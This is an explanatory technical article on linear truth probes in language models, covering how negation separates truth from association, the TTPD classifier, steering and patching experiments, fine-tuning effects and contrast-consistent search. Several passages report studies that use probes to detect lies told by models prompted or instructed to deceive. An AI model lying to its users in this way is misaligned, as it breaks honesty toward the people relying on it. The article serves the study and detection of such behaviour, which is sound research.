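| Berlin is the capital of France. | false | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | false | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France. | true | −0.59 | 0.41 |

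The affirmative probe separates true affirmative sentences from false ones by a wide margin because truth and association shift its score in the same direction. On negated sentences, they shift it in opposite directions, and association has the larger effect (1, versus 0.41 for truth).

The model is only approximate. If individual statements were equally scattered around their averages in both polarities, these scores would predict a d' of about −1.2 (an AUC of about 0.2) for the affirmative probe on negated statements, but the measured reversal was stronger. The true and false averages may have been further apart for negated statements than for affirmative ones, or the negated statements may have been less scattered.

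Vicidomini also looked for the directions without using polarity labels. The method takes the difference between the activations of the true and false versions of each fact, then finds the single direction along which these differences are largest. On a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The formula predicts this when association is stronger than truth. The differences are ±2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and ±2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, so their largest shared component is the longer of t_G and t_P. In this model, a researcher who looks for the largest difference between true and false statements without using labels will find association.

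### Turning the two directions into a classifier

Bürger and colleagues' classifier is called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It needs affirmative and negated training statements, with labels for both truth and polarity. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, give its steps as follows:

1. Subtract the average activation from every training activation.
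2. Use least squares to find the two vectors t_G and t_P for which τ t_G + τp t_P comes closest to the activations.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, and keep its direction. This is the polarity direction.
4. For each statement, compute two numbers, the activation's position along t_G and its position along the polarity direction.
5. Train a logistic regression on these two numbers to predict whether the statement is true.

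The polarity direction in step 3 depends on p alone and shows whether a sentence contains a negation. It is different from t_P, which shows whether the sentence's terms belong together, though some of the literature, including Vicidomini, also calls t_P a polarity direction.

TTPD estimates t_P and then throws it away. The reason for estimating it is to keep association out of t_G. Suppose we used the simpler mass-mean method on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements, with equal numbers of true and false ones in each polarity. The difference between the average true and false activations would be

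2(t_G + m t_P)

where m is the share of affirmative statements minus the share of negated ones. With equal shares, m is 0 and mass-mean probing gives exactly the same direction as step 2. If 90% of the statements are affirmative, m is 0.8 and most of the association remains. On the Qwen figures, the mass-mean direction would get negated statements backwards unless they made up at least about 30% of the training data. The least-squares fit avoids this because it assigns association to t_P, whatever the shares are.

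This calculation also suggests why the extra training improved Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little. With negated statements making up 3% of the data, m is about 0.93. Their probes were neural networks, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but getting the negated statements right would also have lowered their training loss only slightly.

The polarity direction in steps 3 to 5 lets a probe use one threshold for both affirmative and negated sentences. In the earlier example, the Berlin sentences scored 5, 3, −1 and 1. Adding 4 points whenever the polarity direction indicates a negation changes the scores to 5, 3, 3 and 5, so a threshold of 4 separates true from false.

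Both of TTPD's numbers are projections of the activation onto a direction, so the classifier is a linear probe and can't represent anything that logistic regression on the full activation couldn't. Any advantage it has would come from being limited to combining two directions, which leaves it fewer ways to fit accidental features of the training data.

### How well TTPD works

Bürger and colleagues report that TTPD is about 94% accurate on simple statements. They also tested it on lies told in more natural settings, using 52 scenarios, written by other researchers, in which the context gives the model a reason to lie. They recorded LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's replies, and Lennart Bürger, the first author, labelled each one by hand as honest or lying. All the classifiers had to generalise to these replies from training on simple statements.

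In the paper's online summary, TTPD detected the lies with 95 ± 2% accuracy, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS, which uses no truth labels. The figure for TTPD has changed between versions. The abstract on the conference website gives 82% for real-world lies, 11 points above an earlier approach, while the conference slides give 93.8 ± 1.5%.

The comparison is good evidence that TTPD generalises better than ordinary logistic regression from these training statements to these lies. It is weaker evidence that negation explains the difference, because the replies weren't chosen for containing "not". TTPD may do better on them mainly because it has fewer ways to overfit.

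Kaiser and Enderby found the opposite ranking. They trained TTPD, mass-mean probes and logistic regression on yes-or-no questions put to eight models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, and logistic regression was substantially more accurate than the other two. Their test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the probes had less need to generalise. They also added copies of each question with an instruction to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No", so that a probe could learn to ignore the answer the model was about to give. Logistic regression can do this by subtracting a direction that represents the coming answer, which TTPD has no step for. The better choice between the two therefore probably depends on how closely the training data resembles the intended use.

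Results reported for TTPD may also come from slightly different methods. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes TTPD as a regression that predicts truth labels from activations, instead of activations from labels. This version doesn't explicitly separate association from truth. It finds whichever direction best predicts the labels, so it is closer to an ordinary linear probe.

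### Does t_G affect the model's answers?

Researchers can use t_G to read truth from the activations. Marks and Tegmark tested whether changing the activations along a truth direction also changes the model's output. They prompted the model with a few labelled statements followed by an unlabelled one, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'. This statement is:". They added a truth vector to the activations at the statement's last word and closing punctuation if the statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true. In LLaMA-2-13B they did this in layers 8 to 14.

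Their measure uses D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, it is

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as statements that are actually true. For true statements, an effect of 1 means the model labels them as false with the same confidence as statements that are actually false. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-13B from the first version of the paper.

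| Data behind the vector | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities and negated cities | logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and negated cities | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.06 |
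| Likely and unlikely text | mass-mean | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Including negated cities made the vectors more effective, even though the experiment changed only affirmative statements about Spanish words. This fits Bürger and colleagues' account, in which the mass-mean vector is 2(t_G + t_P) when computed from cities alone and 2t_G when computed from both sets. If the model used association to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE", removing t_P should have weakened the effect, but the effect became slightly stronger. This suggests that the model relies on something closer to t_G.

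The gain for mass-mean vectors is small, however. Marks and Tegmark say that the vectors from likely and unlikely text had a much smaller effect. This is clearly right for logistic regression, but the last row of the table shows that the mass-mean vector from that text had an effect of 0.68 on false statements, close to the 0.77 from cities. Large pushes along a vector that has little to do with truth can apparently also make this model output "TRUE". The experiment would be more informative with negated statements, where pushing towards truth and pushing towards association should have opposite effects.

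In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed t_G, the truth direction from TTPD, in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activation at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked these by how closely each feature's direction aligned with t_G and, separately, by how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with t_G were still not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

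They then removed features while the model, instructed to answer deceptively, judged affirmative and negated statements. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that were high only in the t_G ranking changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the features that were high only in the t_G ranking moved the probe's score most, by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

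Part of the difference between 13% and 6% comes from the design, because the shared features had to rank high for their influence on the answer. The difference also shrank, to 12% versus 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The more informative finding is that a quarter of the probe's score could change with little effect on behaviour.

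It's also unclear that the shared features represent truth. Removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as a loss of evidence that the statements were true. But the model had been told to lie, so losing that evidence should have made it more likely to answer "True". The features might instead represent the answer the model is about to give. The model followed the instruction only some of the time (it answered 40% of the statements correctly), so we can't tell from these results which interpretation is right.

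### Is t_G one feature or a mixture?

The formula explains why an affirmative truth direction fails on negated statements. A reader of Bürger and colleagues' online summary asked whether t_G might fail for the same reason. It could be a combination of several features that happen to match on the training statements but might diverge when the text changes, such as when it switches to French.

Language never varies in a training set of English statements, so the problem described earlier applies here too. If the model represents truth as a vector u and the XOR of truth and language as a vector v, then TTPD trained on English statements would learn u + v as t_G, while true and false French statements would separate along u − v.

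Bürger agreed that this possibility can't be ruled out, because nobody can test every change in the text, but replied that t_G comes from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and still generalises to new topics, new types of statement, sentences that end in an exclamation mark and the 52 lying scenarios. If t_G depended heavily on features peculiar to the training set, it should have failed on at least some of these. Bürger also said that confidence that t_G is an elementary feature, "if something like that even exists", would require tests on many more kinds of text.

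This is a reasonable defence of t_G as a tool. It is less convincing as an argument that t_G is a single feature, because a mixture can also keep working under many changes if its largest component does. Later, however, *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions generalized well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

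A probe's accuracy also depends on the subject matter of the statements. Vicidomini compared how well a single direction and a full linear probe could separate true from false affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 45 well-known facts, the single direction had an AUC of 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. On a mixture of two datasets with many kinds of facts, the AUCs fell to 0.638 and 0.841. The model knew fewer of these facts, but that can't explain all of the single direction's drop, because the full probe still recovered much of the information the single direction missed. Vicidomini's explanation is that different categories of fact have partly different truth directions. If that is right, a t_G fitted to a handful of topics is an average over those topics, and how well it works on a new topic depends on how close that topic's direction is to the average.

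## Does the encoding of negated truth depend on the model, the layer and the training?

A truth probe trained on affirmative statements learns a mixture of truth (t_G) and association (t_P). When association is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Their relative strength depends on the model, the layer and the training. Association tends to be stronger in less capable models and in early layers. In two base models, it was still stronger two-thirds of the way through the network, but fine-tuning made truth stronger there.

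### Less capable models

Levinstein and Herrmann blamed their probes for failing on negated statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such failures came from the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic, such as cities or chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations of those statements. They did this for six topics and eight Llama models, with four types of probe: logistic regression, mass-mean, a small neural network and a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. A topic counted as a success if the AUC on the negated statements was above 0.5.

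| Model | Successful topics (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The type of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, so the model evidently mattered more than the probe. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that simple probes can find it where it exists.

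The table shows only that truth outweighs association on more topics in more capable models. A model can fail this test and still have a good truth direction, as Qwen2.5-1.5B would, because success depends on whether t_G is longer than t_P. The test is also lenient, since an AUC of 0.55 counts as a success.

Bao and colleagues show this for only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. This was layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 in the two largest. In Llama-2-7B, this separation peaked clearly only for Spanish words, so for the other five topics there was little reason to prefer the chosen layer to a later one.

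Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for affirmative and negated statements in LLaMA-2-13B were still roughly at right angles at layer 12, so a test at layer 13 could easily succeed on some topics and fail on others. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how early in the network truth becomes more prominent than association.

### Early and late layers

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four instruction-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used affirmative and negated statements about cities, along with harder tasks such as counting and arithmetic. Their most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

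In this model, probes trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would get almost the same score at layer 5 as at layer 20, although the two probes rank negated statements in opposite orders.

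The change follows the balance between the two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. After that, t_G took over and t_P faded. If we treat these shares as proportional to the squared lengths of t_G and t_P, and the two as orthogonal, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions at layer 7 is

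(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58

The angle between the affirmative and negated directions falls from about 126 degrees to 90 degrees at layer 12. It keeps shrinking as t_P weakens, so the two directions point roughly the same way only from the middle layers on.

Bürger and colleagues based their two-direction account on layer 12. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two directions at that layer reflect a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models encode truth. The choice of layer probably also affected the results for Llama-3.1-8B in the table above, because layers 12 and 13 are close to the point where truth overtakes association. The model might have succeeded on more than four topics at a later layer.

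Poulis and colleagues also conclude that the model has not yet computed truth in the early layers. This conclusion may be too strong, because t_G already accounted for about 10% of the variance at layer 7, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B a t_G shorter than t_P still ranked negated statements well. Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements at layer 7, then testing it on each kind separately, could settle whether the model has computed truth by that layer.

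The best evidence that later layers encode more than association comes from arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52." had an average AUC of 0.96 on three kinds of statements about cities: affirmative, negated, and two claims joined by "and". Even if it was perfect on the other two kinds, its AUC on negated statements must have been at least

3 × 0.96 − 2 = 0.88

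The probe ranked most of the negated statements correctly, although its training data contained neither the word "not" nor any city names. A probe that tracked only whether the parts of a statement belong together would have ranked false negated statements above true ones.

Probes also transferred well among these three kinds of statements in the other models, the smallest of which has about 2 billion parameters, so this transfer evidently doesn't require a large model. It could still depend on capability, because newer small models can be more capable than older, larger ones.

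Probing a later layer may not solve the problem in every model. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated facts even in layers near the end of LLaMA-30B. Those statements had more varied wording than the ones about cities, so we can't tell whether the model or the test material explains the different result.

### Asking whether a statement is correct

All of these layer results come from statements presented on their own. In a second set of experiments, Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple affirmative and negated statements about cities, the added text made the truth direction almost orthogonal to the one found without it. Probes trained on the statements alone did much worse at certain layers when the text was added.

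Different wordings of the question produced similar directions, so the change wasn't specific to one phrase. With a prefix of random words, "Green table running bright.", the pattern across layers was much the same as with no prefix. The instruction "Read the following sentence." changed the directions but didn't reproduce the full effect. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference in the layers where truth directions appear. The request to judge the statement therefore seems to have an effect of its own.

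Adding the question raised the arithmetic probe's average AUC on the three kinds of city statements from 0.96 to 1.0, so it must have ranked the negated statements almost perfectly. Asking for a judgement may bring different kinds of truth closer together while moving all of them away from the direction that a probe learns from plain statements. A probe trained on plain statements therefore needs retesting on affirmative and negated statements before use on prompts that ask for a judgement.

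### Fine-tuning and the answers to negated statements

Developers train a base model to predict large amounts of text. They then turn it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their finished versions. For three of them, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, the developers had also released intermediate versions from between the training stages.

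The models were prompted to classify negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," as true or false. The test used 748 pairs of these statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. The answer score was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". The table gives d' for the answers and for a linear probe at the last token of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the network. The highest possible d' is 4.54.

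| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

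The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, as several models did in García-Ferrero and colleagues' benchmark. d' ignores this overall preference for one answer and measures how well a model separates true statements from false ones. OLMo 2 had a weak tendency to rank true negated statements above false ones (AUC about 0.71), while Apertus tended to rank them below (AUC about 0.27). Both models judged the affirmative versions almost perfectly, so they had the necessary information about where the cities were.

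Fine-tuning fixed most or all of this. The Gemma models improved in the same way, but their base versions put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the words "True" and "False", so their base scores are less reliable. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly as base models, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse after supervised fine-tuning.

### Did the base models represent the truth all along?

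Laubrock concludes that every base model represented the truth of the negated statements, but that some failed to use it in their answers. The evidence is that the probe scores for base models are all at the ceiling.

These scores can't support that conclusion. Laubrock trained and tested each of these probes within a single set of statements, so the probes for negated statements were never given affirmative ones. Like the RoBERTa probe trained only on negated statements, they could score well by detecting association and reversing the sign.

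Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would rank negated statements almost perfectly if the probes' signs were reversed. A probe trained only on negated statements could therefore reach the maximum score at those layers.

For each version of a model, Laubrock also trained a probe on the affirmative statements and tested it on the negated ones. This is better evidence, because a probe that detects only association must fail on the negated statements.

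| Model | Base: d' | Base: AUC | After SFT: d' | After SFT: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | 0.18 | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | 0.16 | +3.05 | 0.98 |

In both base models, the direction that separated true from false affirmative statements mostly tracked whether the city and country belonged together. After SFT, it ranked true negated statements above false ones, with very good separation in Apertus and modest separation in OLMo 2. The simplest explanation is that the representation of truth became stronger relative to the representation of association.

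This doesn't show that the base models had no truth direction, because the affirmative probe also failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where t_G worked well. Finding out would require training a probe on both polarities in the base models and testing it on each polarity separately. Without that test, it's possible that OLMo 2 and Apertus represented the truth of negated statements but didn't use it, or that they hadn't adequately combined association with polarity.

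For Qwen3 and OLMo 3, the answers are better evidence than the probes. Apart from rescaling and alternative spellings, a model's answer score is

score = (u("True") − u("False")) · final activation

where u is the vector that the model uses to score a word. This is a position along one fixed direction, just like the score of a linear probe. On negated statements, this score had a d' of 4.54 in both base models. On affirmative statements about diverse facts, it had a d' of 1.94 in Qwen3 and 1.61 in OLMo 3. A direction that tracked only association would have reversed the order for one of the two polarities. So the final layer of both models must contain a direction that separates true from false in the same sense for both.

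The same reasoning applies to OLMo 2 after SFT. Its answers had a d' of 3.36 on negated statements, compared with 0.69 for the affirmative probe, and were near the ceiling on affirmative statements. It therefore had a good shared direction by the last layer, even though a probe trained on affirmative statements at an earlier layer still picked up a lot of association. But a direction defined by the words "True" and "False" can only show what the model is about to answer, so it can't detect a belief that the model doesn't state.

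Laubrock found another sign that fine-tuning changed the relationship between the activations and the answer. Pushing the last token's activation along the direction that separates true from false negated statements moved the fine-tuned models' answers towards the right side more than pushing it along random directions did. It had no clear effect in the base models. Laubrock treats this only as a consistency check, because the direction comes from the same position that produces the answer, where a model that answers well will show a difference between true and false statements.

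### Where the change arises

To find which layers were responsible, Laubrock built hybrid models from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of another. Both OLMo 2 and Apertus still judged negated statements well when the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one. The improvement disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model. The important changes were therefore mainly in layers 9 to 16 of 32, around the depth where truth overtakes association in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

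Activation patching then showed where in the prompt the change appeared. Laubrock ran the fine-tuned model on a prompt, copied its activations at one layer and a chosen set of tokens into the base model, and let the base model finish. The effect is a share of the gap between the two versions:

share = (d' after patching − d' of base model) / (d' of fine-tuned model − d' of base model)

On the 100 pairs used for this experiment, OLMo 2 had a d' of 0.34 before fine-tuning and 3.09 after. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the statement's own tokens into the base model raised the base model's d' to 2.59, which is 82% of the increase from fine-tuning. The activations for all other tokens, and all the layers above, still came from the base model.

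| Layer of OLMo 2 | Statement's tokens | Tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The change appears first in the statement and then moves to the tokens after it, which contain only the instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". By layer 20, the statement's tokens no longer matter, and the last token alone carries 89%. The two columns don't have to add up to 100%, because both sets of tokens can contain the same information.

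In OLMo 2, then, the base model's upper layers could already use a correctly encoded negated statement, but they did not receive one. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning changed only how the model turns an existing representation of truth into an answer.

In Apertus, by contrast, copying the activations of the statement's tokens never closed more than 23% of the gap, while copying those of the tokens after the statement closed 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. This doesn't prove that the computation happens after the statement, because by layer 10 the later tokens already contain information from the statement, passed to them in lower layers. Laubrock notes that replacing the statement's activations at all layers up to a given depth would show whether the computation happens in the statement or after it, but didn't run that experiment.

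The question came before the statement in this prompt, so it could have affected how OLMo 2 encoded the statement. Laubrock tested this by putting the statement first. In OLMo 2, copying the statement's tokens at layer 12 still closed 75% of the gap, although those tokens couldn't contain any information about the later question. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how this model encodes a negated statement even before the question appears. In Apertus, copying the statement's tokens didn't help at any layer.

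This difference matters for belief probes, which usually read the end of a statement. A probe there might detect the effect of fine-tuning in OLMo 2 but could miss the main change in Apertus, which may appear only at the request for an answer.

The two Gemma models fell between these cases. The statement's tokens closed at most 19% of the gap in Gemma 3 4B and at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B. From about the middle of the network onward, the tokens after the statement accounted for nearly all of the change. But at layer 16 of Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement closed 90% of the gap. Fine-tuning may have changed how this model processes the instruction and question as well as the statement.

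### What in the training makes the difference?

Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for requests to judge statements as true or false. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 of them in about 939,000 conversations, and Apertus's contained an estimated 2,300 in 3.7 million, based on a sample. Many of the Apertus examples were mathematical claims with step-by-step reasoning, often including negations. Such examples could have taught the models to take "not" into account, but so could other reasoning tasks in the same data. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 may have learned this earlier, if their pretraining text contained similar exercises.

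Only a controlled training experiment could identify the cause. Laubrock ran one for a different task, judging whether a text was written by a person or an AI. Training on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts made OLMo 2 much better at judging newspaper articles but worse than chance on chat messages, where the signs of AI writing were different. A small number of examples can therefore change which features a model bases its answers on. No one has tested whether training on a similar number of negated statements would make a base model represent their truth.

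Other comparisons of base and fine-tuned models found much less change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with a set of statements that included negated statements about cities and Spanish words. It found that the truth direction was very similar before and after fine-tuning, and that a direction from one version could be used to change the other's answers.

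Du and colleagues also replaced individual activations for a false statement with those for a true one and recorded which tokens and layers moved the answer towards "TRUE". For negated statements about cities, the maps for the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama had a correlation of 0.985. The same places in the network mattered in both versions, but the maps don't show what information those places contain. The maps could also miss smaller changes, because the researchers set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero.

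A similar truth direction is compatible with a reversal on negated statements. Suppose t_G and t_P are orthogonal and keep their directions during fine-tuning, but their lengths change from 0.6 and 1 to 1 and 0.6. The cosine between the affirmative directions before and after is

(0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0.6) / (0.6² + 1²) = 1.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.88

The two directions look similar, but |t_G|² − |t_P|², which determines how the affirmative probe ranks negated statements, changes from −0.64 to +0.64. As a result, the first probe ranks negated statements backwards and the second ranks them correctly.

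Llama may have changed less than OLMo 2 and Apertus. In Bao and colleagues' tests, the base and chat versions succeeded on the same number of topics in three of the four Llama pairs and differed by one topic in the fourth. Either way, a high cosine similarity between two versions' truth directions isn't enough to assume that a probe will treat "not" the same way in both.

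## What does contrast-consistent search need negation to look like?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth direction without labels, relying on the rule that opposite answers to the same question can't both be right. CCS finds truth only if the model encodes the two answers in a particular way. Most published tests of CCS used inputs that end in "Yes" or "No". In an early test on statements with and without "not", CCS did little better than chance.

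### The algorithm

Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions with two possible answers. It has five steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two inputs form a contrast pair.
2. Run both inputs through the model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Otherwise the probe could satisfy the rule just by recognising the last word.
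4. Fit a probe that turns each activation into a probability, by minimising the sum of two losses over all pairs.
5. Decide which end of the probe's direction means "true".

If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" inputs, the two losses for a pair are

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities the probe assigns to a statement and its negation sum to one. A probe could achieve this by giving every input a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero.

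Suppose one direction gives two questions about Berlin the following scores. Before step 3, the average score is 3 for the "Yes" inputs and −3 for the "No" inputs.

| Input | Score before step 3 | Score after step 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Berlin the capital of Germany? Yes | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Is Berlin the capital of Germany? No | −4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Is Berlin the capital of France? Yes | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
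| Is Berlin the capital of France? No | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |

For the Germany question, the consistency loss is (0.88 + 0.27 − 1)², or about 0.02, and the confidence loss is 0.27², or about 0.07. The average total loss over both questions is 0.066, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. The probe's answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.81 for Germany and 0.19 for France.

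Without step 3, the average loss would be even lower, at 0.019, but the probe would output "Yes" for both questions. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the direction is related to truth.

The losses also don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing the direction changes every probability p to 1 − p, and if the probabilities in each pair sum to one, both losses stay the same. Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify the ends without labels. If the probe gives two statements opposite truth values, the claim that both are true must be false, so the end where that claim falls is the "false" end. In their experiments, however, they used whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50%.

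That choice of sign helps any direction, including a random one. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023), random directions had an average accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. On activations from GPT-Neo, random directions did slightly better than CCS. Much of CCS's accuracy above 50% therefore comes from the contrast pairs and the choice of sign rather than from the search.

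### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging whether a review is positive and choosing the more plausible ending of a story. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any preference for one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. GPT-J was the only one of the six that simply generates text from left to right, as current chatbots do. On GPT-J, CCS was 61.7% accurate, the model's own answers 56.0%, and logistic regression 78.1%.

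CCS also seemed to stay accurate when a model's answers got worse. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy, rather than the falsehoods. The result shows that CCS can be more robust than a model's answers, but not that it detects lying.

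### What the two losses require

A linear probe with direction w and constant b scores an activation x as w · x + b, and the two probabilities in a pair sum to one exactly when the two scores sum to zero. Because of step 3, the average of w · x is zero on each side, so if every pair is perfectly consistent, b must be zero too. The consistency loss then requires, for every pair,

w · (x⁺ + x⁻) / 2 = 0

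This means that the midpoint of the pair scores zero. The confidence loss requires a low score for one of the two inputs. With the midpoint at zero, the other must have an equally high one, so

w · (x⁺ − x⁻) / 2

must be far from zero. It is positive for some questions and negative for others, and its sign is the probe's answer. In the Berlin example, the midpoints are at 0.5 and −0.5, and the ends are 1.5 away from them.

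Along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, all scores and midpoints are close to zero, so a small midpoint there is not evidence that the direction represents truth. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, argue that the aim should be a midpoint that is small compared with the overall spread of the scores.

Schouten and Bloem tested this on Llama-2-7B by removing each loss in turn. On three datasets where CCS was 99% to 100% accurate, the confidence loss alone still gave 96% to 100%, but the consistency loss alone gave only 64% to 70%. Adding other ways to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything did not close this gap, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out that solution. They show that it also steers the search towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is prominent in the activations,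 but it can mislead the search when another feature is prominent.

Fry and colleagues tested a similar account of CCS with a simpler loss:

loss = (λ − 1) × D + λ × M

Here D is the average squared difference between the two scores in a pair, M is the average squared sum, and λ sets the balance between making D large and making M small. When λ was chosen to imitate CCS, the simpler loss found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to those from CCS. Separate runs of CCS had a similarity of only 0.78 to each other. When λ was chosen for accuracy, which requires labels, the simpler loss reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS. Taking the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most, with no consistency requirement, gave 73.1%.

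Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS works because of its contrast pairs rather than its particular loss. This is true of their datasets, but the consistency requirement can matter. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the full stop after the answer, the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations was only 51% accurate on statements about cities, while CCS was at least 98% accurate. The direction of second-greatest variation was 97% accurate, so the differences did encode truth, but not along the direction in which they varied most.

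CCS also depends on how often "Yes" is the right answer. Suppose correct answers contribute +1 to the score and incorrect ones −1. If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the average contribution on the "Yes" side is 0.8. Step 3 subtracts this average, which leaves 0.2 for the questions where "Yes" is right and −1.8 for the rest. Most pairs then have hardly any separation along the truth direction, so another direction can easily have a lower loss. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues used only balanced datasets and reports that imbalance can stop CCS from working. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so CCS isn't quite as label-free as it seems.

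### Pairs that differ in "not"

Consider what these requirements mean for a pair such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In the two-direction model, "not" reverses the truth component, t_G, and leaves the association component, t_P, unchanged. Let τ be +1 if the affirmative statement is true and −1 if it is false, with equal numbers of each. Step 3 removes everything that all affirmative statements or all negated statements share, including polarity, and leaves

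affirmative: x⁺ = τ (t_G + t_P)

negated: x⁻ = τ (−t_G + t_P)

half the difference: (x⁺ − x⁻) / 2 = τ t_G

half the sum: (x⁺ + x⁻) / 2 = τ t_P

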